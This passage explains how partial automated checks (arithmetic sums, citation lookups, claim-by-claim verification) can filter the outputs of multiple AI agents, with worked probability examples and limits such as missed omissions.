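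All these percentages count patches that pass the original SWE-bench Verified tests. If a fifth of the committee's passing patches are wrong, as with the leaderboard agents' patches, it solved about 61% of the tasks.

### Tasks with a partial oracle

A program can often check parts of a market analysis, even though it cannot decide whether the whole analysis is right. It can test whether the figures in a table add up, whether each cited page exists and whether a quotation appears on that page. A system can discard candidates that fail such checks before it takes a vote or asks a judge. If a check removes only bad candidates, it raises the average quality of those that remain. For example, if three of five agents copied the same wrong total, adding up the figures can eliminate an answer that would have won the vote.

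The system can check a written report by splitting it into single claims and looking each one up. Each claim has to keep its subject, date and place when it is separated from its paragraph. For example, "Sales rose by 10%" cannot be looked up unless the system records whose sales and in which year. If a claim fails the lookup, the system sends it back for correction or removes it, along with any conclusion that depends on it.

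Suppose a report makes 40 claims, each with an independent 5% chance of being false. On average two are false, and the chance that the whole report is correct is 13%. Thirty of the claims are facts that a source could confirm, and ten are forecasts or judgements. If checking sources finds 80% of the false factual claims and the system removes them, the average number of false claims falls from 2 to 0.8, and the chance that none remain rises to 44%. But 0.5 of the remaining 0.8 are among the forecasts and judgements, which are often the reason someone asked for the report.

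A lookup proves less than any of the other checks, because it shows only that a source contains the claim. The source may be wrong or describe a different product. A lookup also can't detect what a report leaves out. Every claim in a report on a new market could pass, even if the report omits that a competitor is about to launch the same product at half the price.
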